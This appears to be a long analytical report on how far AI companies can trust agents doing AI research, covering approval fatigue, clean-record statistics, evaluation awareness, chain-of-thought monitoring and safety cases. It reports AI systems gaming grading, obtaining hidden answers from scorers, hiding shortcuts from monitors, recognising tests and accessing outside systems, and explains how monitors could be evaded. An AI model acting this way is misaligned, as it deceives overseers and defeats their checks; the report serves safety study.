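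Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many problems they heard of and how many actions they approved. The survey relies on self-reports, and quick approval is reasonable for a familiar, harmless command. But developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where quick approval is harder to justify, reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

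### Why people stop checking

Real reliability is the only good reason to delegate more. If it were also the main reason people do so, they would give agents much more freedom in the jobs agents do best. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities only 2%, so an agent's freedom depends far more on who is using it than on what it is doing. OpenAI's agents succeed at most checks on training runs but fail at most complex coding for inference, so the small difference between activities probably doesn't mean that agents are about equally good at all of them.

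Convenience is another reason. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they are approving. The 93% figure doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful person might accept just as many if 93% of the requests were harmless.

Checking also takes time. If an agent makes 100 approval requests a day and each takes a minute to check, its user spends an hour and 40 minutes a day on them. With four such agents, checking takes almost seven hours a day, which is close to a full-time job.

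Competition makes it harder to spare time for review. Developers in the survey who felt more pressure to keep up with others were also more likely to approve code they didn't fully understand. Companies face the same pressure from rivals that review less.

Finally, people become complacent when a system is usually right. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Someone who approves 100 a day will see a dangerous one about once every two working weeks. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier studies, found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it. The review also found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. An AI company therefore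 can't solve the problem by telling its researchers to be careful.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies use people's approval to train and evaluate models. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, models will learn to produce more of it, which makes the next approval even less careful. They present this loop as a risk and don't show that it has happened. It would be hard to notice because oversight can weaken long before any visible failure, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains.

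One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent acts, and people have to keep up with a long plan as it unfolds. The reply is reasonable, but the rise in interruptions among experienced users suggests that some adaptation is already happening.

### What a good record leaves out

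An agent's skill, manner and test results are the easiest things to see about it. Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which people base trust: how well a machine performs, how it works, and what it is for. A record of finished tasks mostly shows how well the machine performs. Pilots can learn what an autopilot is for by asking its designers, but this works less well for an AI model, because training may produce aims that its designers didn't intend.

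An agent's manner is a particularly poor guide to its reliability, because people react to computers partly as they react to each other. In research that Lee and See cite, people with dominant personalities tended to prefer software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this", while submissive people preferred gentler wording, though the wording had nothing to do with whether the advice was right. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing as a sign of accuracy and put more trust in models that agreed with them.

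Tests have a similar weakness. Code can pass its tests and still be wrong, though developers often assume it is correct. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

Even a perfect record can't rule out rare failures. If an agent fails with probability p on each task, the chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is

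(1 − p)^n

An AI system that fails at a rate of 3 ÷ n still has about a 5% chance of completing n tasks without a failure. So after 1,000 tasks without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. A company that then ran a million such tasks might see 3,000 failures.

The calculation is also too optimistic because it assumes that the next million tasks will resemble the first thousand. Vaid's agents seldom cheated alone, but most cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. An agent that behaves well only when it thinks people are watching could have a clean record until the first task on which it can do lasting harm. Making agents more skilled doesn't solve this and may make failures harder to spot, since half of the developers already found it difficult to see problems in plausible-looking code.

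### Extending trust in steps

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, however capable it is. They describe five levels, each named after the person's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A company could extend trust deliberately by moving an agent up one level for one kind of work, and back down if something went wrong.

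When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, two-thirds of the 175 usable answers mentioned reliability. Fifty-nine percent asked for agents whose freedom was limited, whose actions people could see, or whose mistakes people could undo.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made commitments that fit this approach. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude generally ranks not undermining appropriate human oversight above Claude's other aims. Anthropic chose this ranking because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values without anyone knowing. Anthropic limits this priority to the present phase of AI development, which leaves room to relax it once there is better evidence. The constitution describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, so it isn't evidence that Claude will behave that way.

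OpenAI aims for an automated researcher "under human supervision," but that phrase doesn't specify how much people would supervise. Fortune describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. Its supervisors might see only a monthly summary.

Weston and Foerster (2025), from Meta's AI research lab, want people to stay much more involved. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, they propose building AI specifically to do research with people, which they call co-improvement. Companies would create benchmarks and training data for collaboration at every stage, including choosing problems, designing experiments and analysing errors. They would judge the result by the quality of the research rather than by how many papers an AI could write alone. Weston and Foerster think this would be safer because people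 could steer at each step, and faster because people and AI are good at different things.

In Anthropic's test of research judgement, its best model usually improved on the researcher's poor choices. Anthropic also tested models on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and their suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. This suggests that a researcher who knew when to follow the model's suggestions would do better than either alone. But Anthropic sorted the moments with hindsight, which a researcher wouldn't have when deciding whether to follow a suggestion.

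Collaboration also seems to keep people thinking. Stanford researchers in a programme run by Anthropic studied Claude conversations from April and May 2026. People set the direction in nearly three-quarters of the conversations, and misunderstandings often led them to work out more clearly what they wanted. But these were ordinary users, and few were doing AI research.

The claim that co-improvement is faster holds only while people contribute something that agents can't. Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas, and successful co-improvement to produce a system that can improve itself. At that point, keeping people in every decision would slow a company down, and safety would be the only reason to do it. Co-improvement is more convincing as a way to keep people informed until then.

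### What would make a step reversible?

A company can easily withdraw an agent's permission, but it may struggle to undo what the agent has already done with it. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, by Claude's estimate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agents pause before consequential actions and continue only after a person has made a recorded decision. This would help with deletions and emails, but less with AI research, where a series of harmless-looking changes to training data could together alter the next model. To undo that, a company would need to have saved an earlier model and to know which data the agents had changed. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey kept logs of their agents' actions or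 audited them.

The company also needs people who can still do the work. Anthropic reports that in Shen and Tamkin's trial, the developers who learned with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz a few minutes later. But those who asked the AI for explanations or asked it conceptual questions learned more than those who only had it write code. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI and rotating people between assisted and unassisted work. Both would slow a company somewhat every week to prepare for an emergency that might never come.

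Finally, the company has to be able to keep working after it withdraws trust from a model. OpenAI's experience in August 2026 is encouraging. On August 7, it restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that the model might have critical cyber abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved other models onto the freed chips and made up about 85% of the drop. OpenAI lost little computing time because it had other models to use, but it would have no such substitute if all its models shared a flaw.

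A company that depends heavily on its agents can still switch them off, but it will be very reluctant to. Permissions that expire by default would help, because someone would have to make the case for renewing them. A company could also test its dependence by having one team work without agents for a week. If the team can't keep its experiments running, the company can no longer, in practice, reverse its decision to give agents that work.

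## What evidence would justify that trust?

Good behaviour is a reason to trust an AI system only if an untrustworthy system would probably have behaved worse. By that standard, the evidence available in 2026 was enough for METR to agree with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but not enough to justify letting them do research that nobody checks. Some of that evidence weakened during the year because newer models are better at recognizing tests and can do more without writing down their reasoning.

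### How long would a clean record have to be?

An agent that has completed n tasks without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 3 ÷ n. After 3,000 such tasks, it could still fail about 1,000 times in the next million. Reducing that to one failure in a million would take three million tasks without a failure.

AI companies run enough agents to build up records that long, but they can't easily be sure that the records are clean. If reviewers notice only a share d of failures, the possible failure rate rises to about

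3 ÷ (n × d)

If reviewers notice half of all failures, 3,000 apparently clean tasks are consistent with a failure rate as high as 2,000 per million tasks, or 10,000 per million if reviewers notice only one failure in ten. If an agent hides its failures well, reviewers notice almost none of them, and even a very long clean record is almost worthless as evidence.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' systems. The scan missed a fourth incident because it left out some tests in which Claude had also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. The fourth incident dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

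In the meantime, METR had reviewed Anthropic's safety argument for Opus 4.6 and agreed with its conclusion. METR wrote that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. It was reasonable to consider this, and the January incident happened in a test, not in public use. But METR might have given the clean record less weight if anyone had known about the incident.

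Anthropic's wider search found no other case as severe. The rate of four incidents in 481 million transcripts may be misleadingly low, because Claude probably had no opportunity to do the same thing in most transcripts outside one partner's misconfigured tests. The n in the formula should count only tasks where the agent could have failed in the relevant way.

Those tasks also have to be independent. Suppose an agent has completed 3,000 tasks of only 30 kinds, and whether it fails depends mostly on the kind of task. Its record is then closer to 30 trials than to 3,000. Its chance of failing at a new kind of task, which AI research regularly produces, could be as high as 10%.

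Pachocki gives an example of how unevenly good behaviour carries over to new situations. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they still kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits, violating the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them elsewhere. The agents might have passed thousands of tests of the rule against manipulation without giving any warning of the attack.

A model with hidden aims is a worse problem, because the formula treats failures as random and such a model could choose when to fail.

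Faster progress also leaves less time to build a record. At 100,000 comparable tasks a day, three million tasks take a month. A company that trained a new generation of models every month would finish gathering evidence about each model just as it replaced it, and would then have to start again with the successor. The old record would provide some evidence about the new model if the two were similar, but someone would need to show that they were.

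### Tests that a model may recognize

A company can create a rare situation instead of waiting for one to arise. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it to do so. In rare cases during training, however, it tried to game its grading.

How much a pass is worth depends on how often an untrustworthy model would also pass:

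odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a trustworthy model passes ÷ chance that an untrustworthy model passes)

Suppose a company is 80% confident that a model is trustworthy, which is odds of four to one, and that a trustworthy model passes a test 99% of the time. This is how confident the company should be afterwards:

| Result | If an untrustworthy model passes 90% of the time | If an untrustworthy model passes 10% of the time |
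|---|---|---|
| The model passes | 81% | 98% |
| The model fails | 29% | 4% |

The easier test is worth running because a system will occasionally fail it, and a failure is still alarming. But a pass adds hardly any reason to trust the system, so a company shouldn't present it as reassurance.

Running more of these tests adds limited evidence, because a model that recognizes one test can probably recognize others like it. Ten passes would raise the company's confidence from 80% to about 91% if the results were independent, but if the model can recognize all ten tests, passing them is little more evidence than passing one.

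Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes an untrustworthy model more likely to pass. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes it from evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. A model that recognized every test would be no problem if it were also perfectly invariant. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be consistent in this way.

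The problem was already serious in January 2026, when Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, examined two early versions of Opus 4.6. It found no extreme misalignment, but the model often said it thought it was being tested. According to the system card, Anthropic's report on its safety tests, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo therefore didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment.

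The figures were higher by November. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated tests of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, the model internally treated the situation as a test, and this affected a real choice. The rate was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all slightly older models.

The 43% doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 would have done something bad in all those cases if it had thought they were real. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The model might have become more careful, or it might have taken a risk because it thought nothing was at stake.

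A model can also be dangerous when it wrongly believes that nothing is at stake. In all four of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude was connected to real systems. Companies therefore need to know how a model behaves when it mistakes real use for a test, as well as the reverse.

Excluding transcripts in which a model mentions being tested only partly solves the problem. Anthropic chose its main case studies this way in a July 2026 study of simulated deployments, but said this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness. The remaining transcripts may also be unrepresentative, for instance if a model is least likely to recognize tests in which it has little to gain from misbehaving.

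Training can make tests less informative even if the model never recognizes them as tests. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the published alignment benchmarks. A model could learn what a good answer looks like in the kinds of situations tests cover and behave differently elsewhere.

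To find out how often an untrustworthy model would pass, a company can deliberately train one and see whether its auditors catch it. Anthropic did this in two 2025 studies. Researchers trained a model on fake documents describing made-up biases in the system that scores its answers, and both human and AI auditors uncovered the resulting behaviour. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered this limited evidence because the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger, while METR was more worried about rare or sophisticated misalignment.

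This criticism seems right, and it applies to the 90% and 10% in the example above. A company might find that its tests catch 90% of the misaligned models it can build on purpose, and still not know how well those tests would detect a model that became misaligned unintentionally.

### Can people trust what a model writes to itself?

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it answers. Pachocki explains that OpenAI expected it to be informative because the company rewards the result but doesn't grade the reasoning, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. Much of the model's ability also depends on this reasoning, so a plan too complicated to work out without writing anything down should leave traces.

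OpenAI designed its first reasoning product, o1-preview, to hide the chain of thought from users. Pachocki says the main purpose was to avoid pressure to supervise the reasoning, though the company also wanted to stop rivals from using it to train their own models.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one model read another's reasoning to look for cheating on programming tasks, and at first this worked well. It could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. The weaker GPT-4o could monitor the stronger o3-mini, which was encouraging because people will need to oversee models more capable than any monitor they fully trust.

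*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, called chain-of-thought monitoring promising but imperfect. Like every other known way of overseeing AI, it misses some misbehaviour.

In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
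- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Better initial training has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, OpenAI found models' limited control over their reasoning reassuring. GPT-6 Astra has much more control. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, monitoring Astra by reading its reasoning is substantially less effective than it was for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning.

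The earlier reassurance may never have applied to the whole industry. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this control didn't exist yet.

Google has also shown what happens when a company does put pressure on the reasoning. In one small training run, it accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng quotes the results from Google's safety report:

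| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was going away, when it was getting somewhat worse. If the solutions' features are a good guide to how many shortcuts the model took, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, so the penalty is the likely cause.

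The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any released model. At the end, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts, so a monitor could have caught many of them. Catching some instances is enough to reveal a common habit, but a monitor could miss a single act of sabotage if the model didn't mention it.

Companies don't always know how much pressure their training has put on a model's reasoning. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report, Anthropic first said this pressure was negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that it might not have been. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Mowshowitz, discusses the same issue in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, under a heading about exposing the reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". A company that offers clean reasoning as evidence should therefore also offer a record of how it trained the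 model.

A model might also hide an aim without deciding to. METR suggested that Opus 4 could have learned not to mention misaligned goals as a kind of instinct, though METR considered this unlikely. Still, even a model that needs to write down complicated plans may be able to follow a simple rule, such as "behave well in tests", without writing it down.

Pachocki still hopes to reverse the decline, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests that could show whether such efforts are working. For now, a written plan to deceive people is a serious warning, but finding no such plan is only mildly reassuring, and it becomes less so as models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

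### What can people learn from inside a model?

As a model works, it produces huge sets of numbers that don't appear in its answer. Interpretability researchers try to find patterns in these numbers that correspond to ideas, such as "this is a test", and can then look for the same patterns while the model does something else. This could reveal things the model doesn't write down, including things it can't express in words.

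The best recent example is how Anthropic arrived at its 43% figure for Mythos 5.2. For each transcript, an investigator with interpretability tools examined the model's internal state, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 1 meant no sign that the model thought it was being tested. Scores from 2 to 5 meant weak evidence, or awareness with no connection to anything the model did. Anthropic counted only scores of 6 or more, where the internal evidence connected the awareness to a particular choice.

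This method can detect awareness that never appears in the model's transcript. The result was also unflattering to Anthropic, so the company probably didn't choose the method to make the model look good.

The evidence is weakest on whether noticing a test changes what a model does, since a model may notice that it is being tested and refuse a harmful request without the first causing the second. Researchers could check this by suppressing the internal pattern associated with noticing the test, then running the test again. If the model behaved worse, they would know that the original result was too favourable, and by roughly how much. This would supply the estimate of the effect's direction and size that Cheema found missing, although suppressing the pattern could also disturb the model's other processing.

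Reading a model's internals is much less useful for proving that it has no bad aims. Researchers can look for known patterns, but an unfamiliar aim may not match any of them. Pachocki compares the field to neuroscience. Researchers can discover small mechanisms inside the system, but its behaviour as a whole "evades a description we can fully understand". Even if researchers examined a thousand mechanisms and found nothing wrong, they would still need to know how much of the model they had covered.

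OpenAI is working on monitors that combine a model's written reasoning with direct access to its internals, so they wouldn't depend entirely on what the model writes. But a company that used a monitor's warnings to train the model could repeat Google's mistake by rewarding the model for reasoning in ways the monitor doesn't detect. It would be safer to keep at least one monitor out of training and use it only for checking.

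### Putting the evidence into one argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The closest public examples in AI are Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its own models. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe.

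They considered nine ways this could happen, several of which involve AI research. A model could do poor safety research on purpose, hide weaknesses in code for a later model to use, or poison its successor's training data. It could also keep running inside the company without permission. Three general claims supported the conclusion that all nine were unlikely with Opus 4:

1. It was unreliable on very complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work.
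2. It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
3. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

METR fully agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two. It also agreed that the overall risk was very low. Its main objections were that Opus 4 might have misaligned habits it didn't need to reason about, and that it might recognize tests without saying so.

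METR also criticized Anthropic for saying that sabotaging research would require complicated actions without explaining how it knew this. METR thought that current systems might conceivably be able to sabotage safety research or poison training data if a company took no precautions. It added that a model could slow safety work by steering a team in the wrong direction, as well as by doing its own tasks badly. This objection becomes more serious as people let AI choose more research directions.

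METR's review improved the report. An earlier version of the review listed 23 problems, six of them significant, while the published version listed 12, three of them significant. METR saw an unredacted draft and could question Anthropic's staff. It had planned to interview several employees to check the company's answers but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched Anthropic's.

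The first claim was the strongest part of the case, because a model that can't carry out a complicated plan is fairly safe whatever its aims are. That claim is now weaker, because the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. Companies therefore have to rely more on evidence that their models don't have harmful aims, or that someone would notice if the models tried to cause harm.

METR's doubts about that evidence also grew. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it said that several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It was most concerned that evaluation awareness had weakened Anthropic's alignment tests. The tests had also missed some minor misaligned behaviour, so METR suspected that other misaligned behaviour remained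 undetected.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Mythos Preview (April 2026) separately assessed abilities that a model would need for serious sabotage, including reasoning in ways people can't read, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively. This is better than asking whether a model is capable in general, because a model could be excellent at research and still bad at keeping secrets.

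The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a more detailed argument. It covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that the company had not released, and it treats three kinds of misalignment separately:

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful Anthropic thinks it is | Would Anthropic prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Low expected harm | Likely |
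| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and present only in certain situations | Low expected harm | Likely |

Most of this depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately get around the company's oversight. If that claim is true, the lack of evidence of a serious plot is good evidence that there isn't one. But if it is false, the tests, reasoning and records could all look clean and still be misleading, so the three rows of the table offer less protection than three independent arguments would.

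Anthropic's case for catching sabotage has a similar structure. It argues that a misaligned model would probably have to make many attempts, that monitors would cover many of them, and that someone would notice at least one in time. If monitors catch each attempt with probability c, the chance that k attempts all go unnoticed is

(1 − c)^k

If monitors have a 20% chance of catching each attempt, the chance that 20 attempts all go unnoticed is about 1%. But if there is also a 10% chance that the monitors can't detect the model's method at all, the chance that nobody notices rises to about 11%, and more attempts can never bring it below 10%. Anthropic applies the argument only to reversible harm, and covers irreversible harm with a separate argument.

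To its credit, Anthropic lists the main ways it could be wrong. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, or their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. Evaluation awareness might be more common than it thinks, and misalignment that appears only in certain situations might be harder to find and more harmful. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", which makes its safety argument more believable because it shows that the conclusion can get worse.

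METR's review of this argument was more limited than its 2025 review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight because the reviewers used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. It removed nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. However, Anthropic did remove most of the best evidence from METR's work on the pace of research.

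Three reviews that end in agreement are meaningful support, since METR was willing to criticize many of the steps. But they support a conclusion only about particular models as Anthropic was using them, and don't show that a later model would be safe with more access. Anthropic and METR might also both be overlooking the same problem.

Reviews of a single company also reveal little about its rivals. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they used internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Assessing several companies together makes it easier to see whether a weakness is specific to one company or common across the industry.

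Cotra doubts that the field is ready to verify safety cases. She argues that companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She would rather have outside investigators produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Companies could then copy each other's methods, independent scientists could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could judge how good the investigators were.

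Pachocki, by contrast, wants developers to build up safety cases step by step for more capable systems. The two approaches fit together reasonably well, because a company writing a safety case has to say which claims its conclusion depends on, and those claims most need the evidence Cotra wants. In 2025, METR similarly asked Anthropic to say more clearly which evidence would change the company's conclusion if that evidence turned out to be wrong.

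### How much evidence for how much freedom?

The amount of evidence needed depends on what people would still check and what they could undo. The table below is a synthesis, not an official standard. Each row also requires the evidence in the rows above it.

| What people let AI do | Additional evidence needed | State of the evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write code or analysis that a person checks before using it | Success rates on similar work | Available for many kinds of task |
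| Run experiments in a closed environment while people check a sample | A long clean record on the same kinds of task, and a measured rate at which reviewers notice failures | Companies have long records, but often don't know how many failures they miss |
| Change shared code or training runs without human review | Monitors that catch deliberately planted sabotage, including subtle kinds, and proof that people can undo the changes | Companies monitor their agents, but how well they would catch subtle sabotage is uncertain |
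| Filter data, grade answers or train the next model with little human checking | Tests that untrustworthy models usually fail, reasoning that training hasn't distorted, and internal evidence that agrees with both | Weak, because models recognize many tests and their reasoning is becoming less informative |
| Choose research directions and decide whether successors are safe | A safety case that would hold even if the model were good at hiding things, and outside reviewers who can see all the important evidence | Anthropic's case still depends on its models being unlikely to hide much |

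## Could automated safety research keep up?

AI agents can already speed up safety research when a computer can score the results, and in 2026 they outperformed experienced people at some of it. The strongest reply to the worry that automation will outrun oversight is that the systems that speed up capability research can speed up alignment research too, and these results support it. The reply is less convincing for work that nobody can score, such as deciding whether the evidence shows that a new model is safe.

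OpenAI adopted a version of this plan in 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team gave itself four years to work out how to align superintelligent AI. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team planned to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

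OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024 but kept much of the idea. Pachocki wants the company's increasingly automated research to produce new alignment and monitoring methods. He doubts that people will soon understand how training generalizes to new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI. But he also wants developers to coordinate on slowing down, because progress in alignment "may not sufficiently outstrip progress in general model intelligence".

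Anthropic's version starts from the problem that, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, there are far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. If agents took over the well-specified problems, people could spend their time on vaguer and riskier ones. Anthropic also wants the world to have the option of slowing AI development so that alignment research can catch up. Neither company is therefore relying on automated safety research alone.

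### Can a weaker model supervise a stronger one?

People may one day have to supervise AI systems much more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem by letting a weak model teach a stronger one. The weak teacher makes mistakes. A student that copies them all ends up no better than its teacher, while one that draws on its own knowledge might do almost as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The usual measure is

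performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score after training on correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and training on correct answers would give 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap.

In April 2026, Wen, Leike and colleagues reported an experiment with two small open models. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 hours in total. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings and code. Their best method recovered 97% and cost about $18,000. In the example above, these two results would correspond to scores of 64.6% and 79.4%.

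The agents had the advantage of being able to invent methods, while the people tuned existing ones. The agents also worked more than twice as many hours as two people could in a week, even without sleep. But an agent's hour cost only $22, so a company could easily afford to give agents those extra hours every time.

The agents could also have their answers scored as often as they liked, so part of the 97% may come from luck or from fitting the test. The success was still real, but how much of it carried over to new tasks depended on the task. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on new mathematics tasks and 47% on new coding tasks, which was still twice the human result. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse.

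One of the agents' methods had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they adapted the method too simply. The experiment offers no evidence that such methods work at that scale, though one failed attempt is only weak evidence that they can't.

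Some agents gamed the score. In mathematics, one agent was asked to improve the teacher's supervision of the student, but it told the student to ignore the teacher and choose the most common answer to each problem, because that answer was usually right. Others obtained hidden correct answers from the scoring system. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them.

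People had also chosen the problem and the scoring method, and had given each agent a different, vague starting point. Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, because a single number measured success. Without the different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people had. Anthropic released the code and data, but no outside group appears to have published a replication yet.

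### Ten failures instead of one

A follow-up in August was closer to ordinary safety work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For each problem, five Claude agents had up to 48 hours to find a training method that improved a small open model on several public tests. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. They also helped on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

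Twenty-eight safety researchers competed on seven of the problems, with up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method won on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%. Those figures overstate the agents' advantage, because they compare the best of about 150 attempts with the average of six people's proposals. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one, which would put the best human proposal at roughly 65% to 70%. The people also had no chance to test and revise their ideas.

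The agents' methods may also have made the trained models worse at following instructions. Scores fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Chen and colleagues accepted these methods because each drop was within the margin of error. Their check could detect a collapse in ability but not a moderate decline.

In the result most relevant to automated AI research, a weaker model trained a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for data to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best result closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 had been working to improve scores on the same automated audit that produced these figures, and no one tested whether the gains would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. A later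 version of the study, more modestly titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), says this finding doesn't directly apply to overall alignment.

Agents in this study that started from a researcher's proposal did about as well as those that chose their own direction. But in October, another group's paper, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), found that people still played a pivotal role when agents had to create benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. The results probably differ because Chen and colleagues had already given their agents the benchmarks. Agents may need little guidance once someone has decided what to measure, but making that decision is a large part of safety research.

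### Why safety research may be harder to automate

In April 2025, Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorted research by how people can tell whether it is good:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from safety research |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A score improves | Making a model less sycophantic on a benchmark |
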